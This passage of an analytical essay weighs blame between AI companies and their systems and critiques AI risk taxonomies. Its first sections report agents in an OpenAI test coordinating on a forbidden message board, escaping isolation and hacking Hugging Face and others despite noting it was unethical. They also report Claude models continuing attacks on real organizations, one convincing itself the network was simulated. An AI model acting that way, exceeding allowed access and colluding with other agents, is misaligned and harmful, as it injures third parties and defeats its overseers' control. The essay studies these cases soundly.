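Each of these is a fact about how OpenAI built or ran the system. The company switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them, but that does not explain the missing monitors, which watch a model without limiting it. Cheating was not a new problem either. OpenAI's account illustrates it with a boat-racing game from a decade earlier, in which an AI circled to collect points and never finished the race. Hendrycks and colleagues had used the same game to explain proxy gaming.

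The company also had warnings, according to the technical report OpenAI published the same day. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the forbidden message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. On July 5, responders found a serious compromise of an internal system. They repaired the system, and tests resumed on July 7. The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11.

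The blog post concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report says only that they "could have". "Should have" is close to saying that the company was negligent, because it means that the company fell short of what it owed, whereas "could have" means only that an earlier response was possible. The technical report also calls the incident the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is hard to reconcile with six weeks of warnings.

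METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day. METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organization. The agents are the subject almost throughout the report. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 that were already on the board before it began, more than 90 percent quickly took part, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. People remain in the background, often only implied by phrases that name nobody, such as agents "meant to be isolated from one another".

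The terms of the investigation explain much of this. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, how the behavior arose in training, and OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, though METR says it removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, but admits it kept in mind the danger of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in. None of this makes the findings wrong, but the agreed scope meant the report would focus on the agents rather than on OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to lead or review such inquiries and to have access to training data, which would let them examine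 the developer's role.

Agents also divided up work, took on goals from one another and sometimes argued about ethics, and a few refused to join. Treating the incident as a product defect leaves this out. Brookings says that AI systems do not choose their objectives. That is true of the task OpenAI assigned, but much less true of what some agents were doing by July 11. OpenAI describes agents that stopped reasoning about their own tasks and worked for the group instead. If the agents are compared to employees, most resemble someone who burgles an office to finish his boss's assignment, and the boss may well be liable for that. The agents that had dropped their assignments are closer to the driver who abandoned his route. No court has applied the comparison to the incident, and an agent's departure from its task could still be the result of a product defect.

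The press described the incident both ways. On July 29, Fortune (2026) wrote that "the AI didn't know it was hacking", which METR's findings later contradicted. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on the company instead, saying it "missed and failed to act on" the signs. The agents had also hacked a customer of Modal, a cloud company. In a statement to Reuters that Willison (2026) reproduces, Modal's technology chief said that Modal itself was not compromised. Critics have in mind the sort of wording he used, which mentioned the customer's mistake and "the rogue agent" but, in that passage, did not mention OpenAI.

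Axios reports that in the last week of August, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the incident, and that other state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve internal documents. Such documents could show who knew about the agents in May and why the test continued in June, which METR's terms did not cover. The agent language in the earlier accounts evidently did not persuade these officials to look only at the machines. The subpoena does not settle whether the company will be held responsible for anything.

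### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during these runs. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies in a closed environment, and their instructions said that they had no internet access. They did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that helped run the tests.

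It is as if a security firm told an employee to break into a mock-up of a house but gave him the address of a real one. The firm is to blame for the broken window. But if he then sees signs that people live there, such as family photographs and a warm kettle, and keeps going, he is partly to blame too.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that its target was real, but continued. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated and released malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

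Anthropic calls the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software around a model that lets it use tools. It argued against the word "misalignment" and described a mistake in its own procedures and its partner's. If the word were a convenient way to blame the machine, one would expect a company in this position to use it. Anthropic's choice is some of the best evidence for the reply that calling a model misaligned blames its developer. Admitting to a bad test set-up is less damaging for the company, because customers buy the model and never see the set-up.

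For the same reason, the label deserves some suspicion. Shah and colleagues ask whether the system knew it was doing harm, and by that test most of what Claude did looks like a mistake. Opus 4.7's conduct after it recognized the target looks more like misalignment, though in two of the four runs it assumed the real company was part of the exercise. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5's behavior fell short and needs more training.

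The account is worded much like OpenAI's. Claude "compromised" the organizations, a sentence PBS repeated, while sentences about the human side often have an abstraction as their subject, such as "a misconfiguration" that left the machines online. The press went further, and *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) describes an escape that did not happen. Anthropic says in its own report, which is the best correction, that no model deliberately tried to escape and that the way to the internet was open. The human-like description did what Brookings fears by making two companies' carelessness look like a machine's cunning.

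Anthropic writes that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with "a blameless postmortem culture". This accepts the duty to prevent the next break-in, but the words "as if" leave open who is to blame for the last one. In a blameless postmortem, engineers look for flaws in a process without punishing whoever made the error, so that people will report errors honestly. This is a good way to treat employees, but the three organizations are not Anthropic's employees. The worst affected had several hundred rows of its database exposed, and it has no reason to give up a claim for damages so that Anthropic's engineers can speak freely.

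## Company conduct in the race and organizational categories

A company blamed for misuse can point to the user, and one blamed for misalignment can point to the machine. Shifting blame is harder in the other two categories used by Hendrycks and colleagues, AI race and organizational risks, because they describe how companies and governments themselves behave. Defenders of the 2023 scheme can therefore reply that a taxonomy meant to protect AI companies would be unlikely to give half its categories to such conduct. Hendrycks and colleagues never made this reply to a critic, but their chapters on the two categories support it. The reply doesn't work for the current taxonomies, which have no organizational category.

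### What the two chapters hold against companies

The account of competition between companies starts with Microsoft. When it launched its AI search engine in February 2023, chief executive Satya Nadella said that a race was starting and that the company would move fast. Another executive, Sam Schillace, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about things Microsoft could fix later.

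Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with three older disasters. In the 1960s, Ford was losing American customers to imported cars, so it planned to design and build a new model, the Pinto, in only 25 months. The fuel tank sat near the rear bumper and could explode in a rear-end collision. Many people died in the fires, and a jury found Ford liable. Ford's president at the time often said that safety doesn't sell. Boeing rushed out an updated 737 to compete with Airbus, without adequately testing a new stabilizing system or training pilots enough, and 346 people died in two crashes. In 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, run by a subsidiary of Union Carbide, leaked gas that killed thousands and injured up to half a million. The company had been saving money on maintenance and training as its profits fell.

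In all of these cases, people blame managers who put money before safety. Bhopal fits the race category least well, because a company can neglect maintenance to save money even if it has no rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues say only that people often consider the disaster a consequence of competitive pressure.

The chapter on organizational risks describes failures that can happen even without competition. One is "safetywashing", in which a company exaggerates its commitment to safety. For example, it might advertise that commitment while almost none of its staff work on safety, or present improvements in an AI's reasoning, which mainly make it more capable, as progress in teaching it human values. Hendrycks and colleagues write that developers that are weak on safety treat it as a box-ticking exercise, and that the people they hire often do not care about it. They cite an estimate that researchers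 publish fifty papers on making AI more capable for every one on making it safer, and suggest that at least 30 percent of a company's research scientists should work on safety.

Hendrycks and colleagues' strictest demand is that companies bear the burden of proof. Before a company may start training a system, it would have to make a positive case that its plans are safe. It would have to predict what the system will be able to do, explain how it will monitor and secure the system, and show that it makes such decisions soundly. They consider outside testers insufficient, because a company can find problems that outsiders cannot. Hendrycks and colleagues borrow the comparison that nobody needs evidence that a gun is loaded before declining to play Russian roulette.

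This demand would change who is to blame when nobody knew about a danger. As long as critics have to prove that a system is dangerous, a company can escape blame because it didn't know, as OpenAI hoped to in the Florida State University case. If the company has to prove that the system is safe, not knowing is itself a failure to do its duty.

### Pressure as an explanation and as an excuse

The trouble is that the race chapter says competition "compels" the same companies, and that even those that want to take more care "are likely to be swept along". Hendrycks and colleagues use OpenAI as an example. It started as a nonprofit in 2015 and moved to a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 because it needed capital to keep up with richer rivals. Many of its safety-minded employees left to found Anthropic, which then became convinced that it had to sell products too. Hendrycks and colleagues say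 that many people at both companies sincerely care about safety, but that their values cannot withstand what the paper calls evolutionary pressures.

An explanation is the reason somebody acted, and an excuse is a reason to blame him less. If a bank clerk opens the safe because a robber is pointing a gun at him, the threat both explains and excuses what he did. If he opens it to pay his gambling debts, the debts explain the theft but do not excuse it. Whether a reason excuses him depends largely on how bad his alternative was and whether he got himself into the situation.

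A company that refuses to hurry may lose customers and investors, or even go out of business. Those are serious losses, but courts do not accept them as a reason for selling dangerous cars, and the popularity of imports did not save Ford. No one forced the founders of an AI company to enter the race, either. The chapter's strongest case for compulsion is about war. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who think that automating their weapons carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of them, while holding back carries a 99 percent chance of defeat. Leaders who regard defeat as the end of their nation might accept the 10 percent risk. Losing in a market is much less serious, so the argument applies poorly to companies, though the chapter uses much the same language for both.

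"Compelled" can also mean two things. Suppose two companies each have to decide whether to spend an extra year on safety tests. The table shows the first company's profit in billions of dollars, and the second company faces the same choices and profits.

| | The rival tests | The rival rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company tests | 10 | 4 |
| The company rushes | 14 | 6 |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns more by rushing. Both companies therefore rush and earn 6 each, although they would earn 10 each if both tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that rushing while the rival tests earns only 8, perhaps because customers distrust the untested product. A company that trusts its rival to test then does best by testing too, and it will rush only if it fears that the rival will rush.

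If a company rushes because of pressure from its rival, "swept along" describes it fairly. If it would rush even if its rival behaved perfectly, "temptation" is the better word, and the company is putting its rival under the pressure that both complain about. Hendrycks and colleagues do not separate these cases. It is unclear which better describes the AI industry, and the answer probably differs from company to company.

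### Who gains from the race

Hendrycks and colleagues define the race as one in which competition drives people to deploy unsafe AI "despite this being in no one's best interest". The table shows this for the two companies but leaves out everyone else. A company that earns 6 still makes a profit, while the people an untested product hurts only lose.

The chapter partly contradicts the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the benefits of economic activity may be uneven, which gives those who benefit most a reason to disregard the harm to others. Later they warn that mass unemployment could make people dependent on the owners of AI systems. Their phrase holds only if the race ends in catastrophe, in which case they think the AIs would win.

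Anthropic (2026) has announced that it raised $65 billion from investors at a valuation of $965 billion, and that it has filed confidential draft papers with the US securities regulator, a first step toward selling shares to the public. Quartz reports that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as the "trap" in a January 2026 essay, and suggests that the essay also serves to position the company. Both readings can be true, since a person can be caught in the trap and still profit from it. Shareholders keep the gains if no disaster happens, but the whole world shares the loss if one does, so racing may be in the interest of someone with a large enough stake, even at a risk he would call unacceptable for everyone else.

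The phrase "in no one's best interest" is therefore the most misleading in the chapter, because it makes a conflict between the people who profit and the people who bear the risk look like a misunderstanding among people who all want the same thing.

### Why the pressure is a reason for rules

The best defense of the race category is that if competitive pressure explains what companies do, it also shows why rules have to bind all of them. If an executive rushes because a competitor does, replacing the executive changes little, because the successor will face the same competitor. A rule can change what is profitable for both companies. If a regulator fined any company $5 billion for skipping the tests, rushing in the table would earn 9 instead of 14 when the rival tests, and 1 instead of 6 when the rival rushes. Testing would then earn more whatever the rival does, so neither company would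 have to trust the other.

Hendrycks and colleagues similarly want regulation to hold developers to a common standard so that nobody can gain by cutting corners. Their paper asks regulators to write AI rules before a catastrophe, unlike the rules of aviation, which people often say are "written in blood". It says the rules should reward companies for being safer, not for having more money and better lawyers, and that regulators should have independent staff and not rely on large companies for expertise.

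They also want the law to make companies justify and report where their training data comes from. They write that companies' decisions to use hateful material or personal data contribute to the frenzied pace of development. This is much more critical of the companies than "swept along", because it treats their own choices as contributing to the race.

Shah's worry that the word "structural" clears everyone of blame is weaker once such rules exist. Without a speed limit, a driver can say he was only keeping up with traffic, but once there is a limit, he is breaking the law however many others are speeding too. Critics who want companies to take the blame and authors who want to change incentives can therefore support the same law.

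A company can defend its conduct by pointing to competition only if it accepts rules that would bind its competitors too. If it opposes such rules, it helps keep up the pressure it cites. Several large AI companies opposed California's SB 1047, which would have bound their largest rivals as well. They may have had good objections to the bill, but they could not consistently say that they would gladly take more care if their rivals had to.

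### Inevitable accidents and hidden knowledge

The organizational category also has a troublesome word, "inevitable," which Hendrycks and colleagues use to describe accidents even without competition or malice. They take this idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that small faults in complex systems combine in ways nobody can fully foresee. At Three Mile Island, for example, a yellow maintenance tag covered the lights that would have shown the operators that a valve was closed.

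Hendrycks and colleagues call accidents "inevitable" but conclude that an organization must keep them from growing into catastrophes. Because accidents are predictable, we can blame an organization that hasn't prepared for them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people study every near miss, and recommend several layers of defense, so that one layer catches what another lets through. They also attribute the loss of the Challenger space shuttle to "organizational negligence", so they clearly do not think that calling something an accident excuses it.

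Perrow thought that if a technology is bound to have accidents and those accidents could be catastrophic, people should consider doing without it, and he recommended abandoning nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues use his premise, but mainly to argue for better management.

A bigger problem is their list of products whose dangers took years to discover. It includes lead, asbestos, the radium paint that poisoned factory workers, tobacco, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects. They conclude that companies should release new technology slowly, so that its flaws can be found before they reach many people.

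The ozone example fits well because for decades hardly anyone suspected that the gases were harmful. Tobacco does not fit, because researchers had published strong evidence by the early 1950s that smoking causes lung cancer. In 2006, US federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major cigarette companies had conspired for about half a century to deceive the public about smoking's dangers. She found that they had publicly denied what they acknowledged internally and had suppressed research. An appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009. Asbestos is similar. In 1935, the president of one asbestos company wrote to a lawyer at another that the less anyone said about asbestos, the better off they were.

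A flaw can take years to come to light because nobody has found it, or because the people who found it are keeping quiet. Slow release helps in the first case but does little in the second, because a company can hide its results however slowly it releases a product. The public then needs access to documents, protection for employees who speak out, and courts that punish concealment. Hendrycks and colleagues present a fraud as a gap in knowledge by putting tobacco on a list of late discoveries. This is probably carelessness rather than a wish to protect anybody, but it is the kind of mistake that the blame-shifting charge is about.

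Most of the chapter's remedies suit an honest company. They include a chief risk officer, an internal audit team that reports to the board, review of research before publication, and outside testers. Cigarette companies employed scientists and lawyers who knew the facts, but that did not help smokers. In the story "Weak Safety Culture", a gag clause silences the risk officer, which shows that Hendrycks and colleagues understood the problem, but none of their suggestions for organizations would forbid such clauses. The months before the attack on Hugging Face resembled that story more than a late discovery, because people at OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks before outsiders learned of them.

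### Challenger and the missing competition

Hendrycks and colleagues use the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which killed all seven people on board in January 1986, to show that disasters happen "even when competitive pressures are low". They write that the space race with the Soviet Union had largely faded by then and that there was no urgent need to outperform a rival. The example is important to their taxonomy because it gives them a reason to separate organizational risks from the AI race.

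The presidential Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger disaster, gave a different account. Rubber seals in one of the shuttle's booster rockets had failed in the cold. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers overruled them, at the urging of NASA officials, to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the country's reliance on the shuttle had put NASA under relentless pressure to fly more often. NASA was aiming for 24 flights a year and selling launches to satellite owners who could also use Europe's Ariane rocket. The space race had died down, but Thiokol was still afraid of displeasing its client, and NASA was still trying to keep its promises to customers and Congress.

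The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) gives more support to the idea of organizational risk. She rejected the popular story that managers knowingly risked the astronauts' lives to keep to a schedule. The booster seals had shown damage on earlier flights, and each time the shuttle came home safely, engineers and managers raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. By the night before the launch, most of them saw a dangerous launch as an ordinary one, and she found that they had mostly followed the rules.

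Yet Vaughan thought the pressure was real. In her account, NASA had competed for scarce money for years and sold the shuttle as a businesslike service, and the need to keep flying had become part of how its people thought. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to this when they blame a "launch culture" that put the pace of launches ahead of safety, but they do not ask why the pace mattered so much.

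Their general claim may still hold, because other examples support it better. Chernobyl was a state-run plant with no international competitor. The 1979 anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people, fits less well, since it came from a Soviet military laboratory in the middle of the Cold War. In the dispute about blame, Challenger shows that classifying a failure as "organizational" can hide outside pressure, just as classifying it under the race can hide decisions made inside the organization. An inquiry into an AI company would need to look for both.

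### Anthropic's revised pledge

The clearest evidence on how much choice AI companies have comes from Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets out how the company will handle catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause developing and deploying its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026.

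The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the responsible one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic is now making the race chapter's argument about itself, almost word for word.

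However, the policy says the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". The company gave up its promise because it expected pressure, before that pressure had made the promise impractical to keep. According to the post in which Anthropic announced the change, it had so far been able to adopt its strictest safeguards on its own and at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy. On this account, Anthropic had led its competitors rather than being swept along by careless ones.

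Anthropic's other reasons are that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that some safeguards it might need later may be impossible without outside help. It cites a report in which RAND, a research organization, said that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". But under the old policy, a company that could not build the safeguards was supposed to pause, and any company can pause by itself, though doing so has drawbacks.

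Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still has its appendix on competitors and still provides for delaying "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one, in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own as long as it needs to contain the risk, but only while it believes that it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay its own until it can match their precautions. Neither promise applies when a competitor is close behind and careless, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most and is also one of the most dangerous situations.

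Whether Anthropic is right to continue in that case depends on how its presence affects the other companies. Suppose four careless companies each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a fifth, careful one has a 1 percent chance. The chance that at least one of the five causes a catastrophe is about 8.7 percent. If the careful company stops, this falls to about 7.8 percent. Staying in the race makes the world safer only if the careful company's research and example cut each rival's risk by at least an eighth, from 2 percent to about 1.75. That is conceivable, given how quickly others copied Anthropic's first policy. But Anthropic is making this estimate itself, and it is the company that would have to stop.

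To its credit, Anthropic changed the policy openly. It says it chose not to define the higher safety levels so loosely that compliance would be easy. If it goes ahead mainly on the grounds that rivals pose similar risks, it has promised to publish an analysis of the competition, and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to look after the company's public mission, must both approve. It has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns, a protection the risk officer in the story lacked.

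Semafor adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement. The February revision shows only that Anthropic decided the drawbacks of slowing down alone might be too great and the benefits too small, not that doing so was impossible. The race explains the decision and may even justify it, but people at Anthropic still made it and can be asked to defend it.

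### Calls to slow down, and critics of race talk

In July and September 2026, staff and leaders of AI companies called for a coordinated slowdown. In the table, this would be a move from the cell where both companies rush to the cell where both test. The calls are good evidence that some people inside the industry dislike the race, as Hendrycks and colleagues assumed. They are weaker evidence that a company has no choice, because an executive asking for a joint slowdown would use the same words whether he was unable to slow down alone or merely unwilling to accept the losses.

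Once leaders of rival companies say in public that they would like to go slower together, they can't as easily use each other's eagerness as an excuse. They would still have to agree on terms and check that everyone keeps them. Competition law may limit what rivals can agree on in private, and companies abroad may refuse to join, so governments would probably have to take part. The leaders can do a great deal to bring that about, starting with what their lobbyists ask for.

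Some critics think that talk of a race does harm even when the speaker wants to stop it. In a 2018 paper, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who now co-leads the program behind the World Internet Conference's taxonomy, warned that the rhetoric of an AI race for strategic advantage could make countries feel insecure, discourage them from talking to each other, and tempt developers to skimp on safety, even if nobody was racing. They recommended describing AI as something countries could develop together for the common good. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh went further and called the idea of a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence a dangerous fiction, saying he found little evidence that China was racing.

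*AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's institute for global affairs, is more scornful. It dismisses *AI 2027* as speculative science fiction. In that widely read scenario, which has one ending called "Slowdown" and another called "Race", developers keep building more capable AI because they believe they would otherwise lose catastrophically to China. Their belief matters even if it is false, because people who believe in a race will behave as if there were one, and over time this makes the belief true.

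This criticism partly applies to Hendrycks and colleagues. They compare AI to the nuclear arms race, and their chapter gives little attention to how far other countries are really racing. But they use the comparison to argue for cooperation, and they want international agreements to come with robust verification so that governments can check what their rivals are doing. Amodei's January essay has a similar mixture. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he called the coming passage "both turbulent and inevitable" while warning of civilization-level damage unless people intervene quickly and wisely. A reader who remembers the race and the inevitability but forgets the proposals could easily conclude that their own country should speed up.

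## The charge that the categories leave out politics

The charge about politics is that the taxonomies discourage readers from asking who decided that a company should build such systems at all. A reader can blame every company in a taxonomy for its conduct without asking this, so the charge could hold even if all the replies about blame succeeded. Testing it requires some idea of what makes a matter political.

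In 2007, the political scientist Colin Hay defined politics as "the capacity for agency and deliberation in situations of genuine collective or social choice", as quoted in Leighton's review, *Why We Hate politics by Colin Hay*. By this definition, a town's decision about whether to build a flood wall and who pays for it is political, but the weather is not. Hay ranks issues by how far people treat them as open to such choices. Issues that governments deal with are at the top, followed by matters of public debate, private matters, and things that people regard as fate. To depoliticize an issue is to move it down this ranking. One of Hay's examples is environmental damage, which governments have partly left to shoppers to fix through what they buy.

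Flinders and Buller (2006), in *Depoliticisation*, distinguish the tactics that politicians use. A government can delegate a decision to an independent body such as a central bank, bind itself to a fixed rule, or persuade people that the matter is beyond anyone's control, as ministers often do with globalization. Researchers who write taxonomies mostly hold no office, so this framework has to be extended before it applies to them. Policy & Politics' *Rethinking Depoliticisation* makes the general criticism that studies of ministers ignore everyone else who can depoliticize an issue, and Wood and Flinders (2014), in *Rethinking depoliticisation*, extend the idea beyond government, including to the way people talk about an issue.

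Someone who talks or writes about AI can depoliticize it in three ways:

- Delegation. The writer treats a decision as a job for technical experts, for example by asking only how to make a system safe and never who should approve it.
- Inevitability. The writer presents something people are choosing to do as something that is going to happen anyway.
- Omission. The writer leaves a matter off the list that officials will work from.

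Delegation and inevitability come almost directly from Flinders and Buller. Omission is closer to an older idea from Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who argued in 1962 that people can exercise power by keeping a subject off the agenda.

Depoliticization isn't always bad. Many people want independent central banks because they expect ministers to set interest rates with the next election in mind. Flinders and Buller note that the World Bank and the United Nations have promoted depoliticization as a way to strengthen governments. Critics of the taxonomies therefore have to show that citizens ought to decide a matter, not merely that experts are handling it.

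### What the critics object to

The complaint about delegation is the most common. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former science adviser in the Biden White House, called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate. They want a sociotechnical approach, which studies the people and institutions around a machine as well as the machine. Deb Raji and Roel Dobbe reviewed real failures of AI systems for the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the AI industry. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) summarizes their conclusion that understanding how such systems fail in practice requires a wider framing.

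Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government set up in 2023, is a good example of what these critics mean. In its first progress report, quoted in a blog post from the Edinburgh Futures Institute, the taskforce called technical evaluations "critical" and said the government was hiring technical experts "at start-up speed". Its advisory board covered AI research and national security, with no obvious place for people who study labor, welfare or discrimination.

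Ahmed, Jazwinska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examined how AI safety experts came to agree with one another. They trace the community's ideas to worries about existential risk and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and describe how those ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* uses their work to argue that this culture drives much of today's research and policymaking. The study shows that a government consulting experts on AI safety may get the views of people who learned the subject in the same few places. It doesn't show that the ideas are wrong, since most movements, including the critics' own, recruit, publish and give prizes.

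*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that technology's course is not inevitable. It says that people make technologies and can therefore govern them, as the histories of nuclear weapons, biotechnology and the polygraph show, and that self-policing by technical experts is never enough. AI Now had already insisted in a 2023 report that nothing about AI is inevitable. Both criticize how people talk about AI in general, but their criticism also applies to any taxonomy that takes ever more powerful systems as given and lists only what might go wrong.

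Critics who complain about omission usually mean present harms. In a *TIME* article that Data & Society summarizes, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, who later joined AI Now, found it contradictory to demand regulation because future AI might be dangerous while claiming that existing harms don't warrant it. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, which focuses on workers, argues that politicians like the phrase "safe AI" because it unites competing camps, but that it leads to standards and reporting requirements and leaves out the constant surveillance and loss of worker power that make AI profitable.

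Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, make the most careful version of the complaint. They defend a simple definition, on which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They observe that people in the field often talk as if AI safety covered only catastrophes from future systems. Under the simple definition, bias and invasions of privacy are safety problems like any others, and anyone who leaves them out should give a reason.

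The critics object to what a taxonomy contains and to who its authors expect will deal with the risks, not to taxonomies as such. Data & Society's reading list recommends one, by Renee Shelby and colleagues, that sorts the harms of algorithms and pays attention to social context.

### Whether catastrophes crowd out present harms

In the appendix to their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues take up a question any of these critics might ask, which is whether attention to catastrophic risks would "drown out today's urgent risks from AIs". They answer that people can address both kinds of risk at once, just as they study several diseases at the same time and worry about both climate change and nuclear war. They add that safety work should start early, citing a report for the US Department of Defense that found about 75 percent of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its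 development.

The comparison with diseases does not fully support their argument. Medical researchers study many diseases at once, but they also compete for the same grants, and patients' groups lobby hard over the shares. Attention to AI is limited in the same way. A parliament may have time for only one AI bill, and a company has one safety budget. Lazar and Nelson point out that large AI companies were reportedly investing in the young field of AI safety while they cut the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. This fits the critics' fear, but the companies might have cut those teams to save money even without the new investment.

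There is better evidence about the public, and it favors Hendrycks and colleagues. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published three survey experiments in 2025 with 10,800 participants. People who read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments could not test how a ministry chooses which of two teams to fund.

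Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that present and future harms are connected. In the appendix, they write that AI could worsen inequality and that mass surveillance could end in a totalitarian regime nobody can remove. Near the end of the paper, they add that it makes no practical sense to reduce existential risk while ignoring other risks. A society that gets used to smaller harms may "drift into danger", a phrase they take from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. They therefore want broad social measures alongside technical work on control. Khlaaf similarly argues that the failure to prevent today's harms shows how poorly prepared people are for worse ones.

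This is a serious answer to the complaint about omission, but under it a harm belongs on the list only if it leads to something bigger. Suppose a welfare office uses a faulty program that wrongly stops payments to 2,000 families. That is unlikely to end in a catastrophe, so on this argument it matters mainly as practice for larger problems. The hospital software that underestimated how sick Black patients were gets the same treatment. Hendrycks and colleagues include it as an example of proxy gaming, which correctly describes the fault. But that description turns a question about how a health system treats Black patients into a question about choosing better targets, which makes the case a job for engineers.

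The reply does not address inevitability, because someone can care equally about present and future harms and still think that nobody could have chosen otherwise.

### Informing governments without advising them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarizes evidence for governments and does not recommend particular policies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has long followed a similar rule, describing its work as relevant to policy without prescribing any. The rule is part of the AI report's task and not a reply to critics, but it does answer the charge that experts are taking over decisions that belong to citizens, because it leaves those decisions to governments.

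The report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has kept his own politics out of it. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The second condition is political. Including it in the report would have turned an assessment into a petition, and many of the governments involved would probably have withdrawn.

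Whether the rule works depends partly on which experts do the summarizing. The report's secretariat is in Britain's AI Security Institute, which grew out of the taskforce that was rapidly hiring technical staff. But the 2025 edition listed Nelson among its senior advisers, along with the economist Daron Acemoglu and Arvind Narayanan, the critic of model-based safety. So at least some people who thought the field too narrow had a chance to say so from the inside. America's National AI Advisory Committee also concluded, after consulting two panels of experts, that a narrow view of AI safety gives an incomplete picture of it.

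The rule doesn't answer the complaint about omission. A doctor who explains the risks of two operations and lets the patient choose is respecting her. But if he doesn't mention that she could also go without surgery, he heavily influences her decision without recommending anything. The 2026 report leaves bias, privacy and similar subjects to other assessments, which is a fair division of labor if officials read those too. If they read only this one, its scope will determine what they discuss.

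Critics would say the choice is never neutral. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who argue that shaping how people discuss the AI industry "is itself a form of power". They think the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in their own journals. That claim is hard to test, and it applies less to an assessment sponsored by many governments than to a journal whose contributors work for AI companies. But their basic point holds for any list, including their own. An author cannot include everything, so an honest one says what is missing and why, as the 2026 report does.

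The report has a better answer to the charge that it treats AI as inevitable than critics might expect. The 2025 edition ended its summary by saying that AI does not simply happen to people and that their choices will determine its future. The forecasts are harder to defend. A forecast that systems will probably be able to do some task by 2030 assumes that companies will keep spending and that governments will let them. Readers easily forget this assumption and mistake a prediction about people's choices for one about something no one controls.

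### Independent regulators and public control

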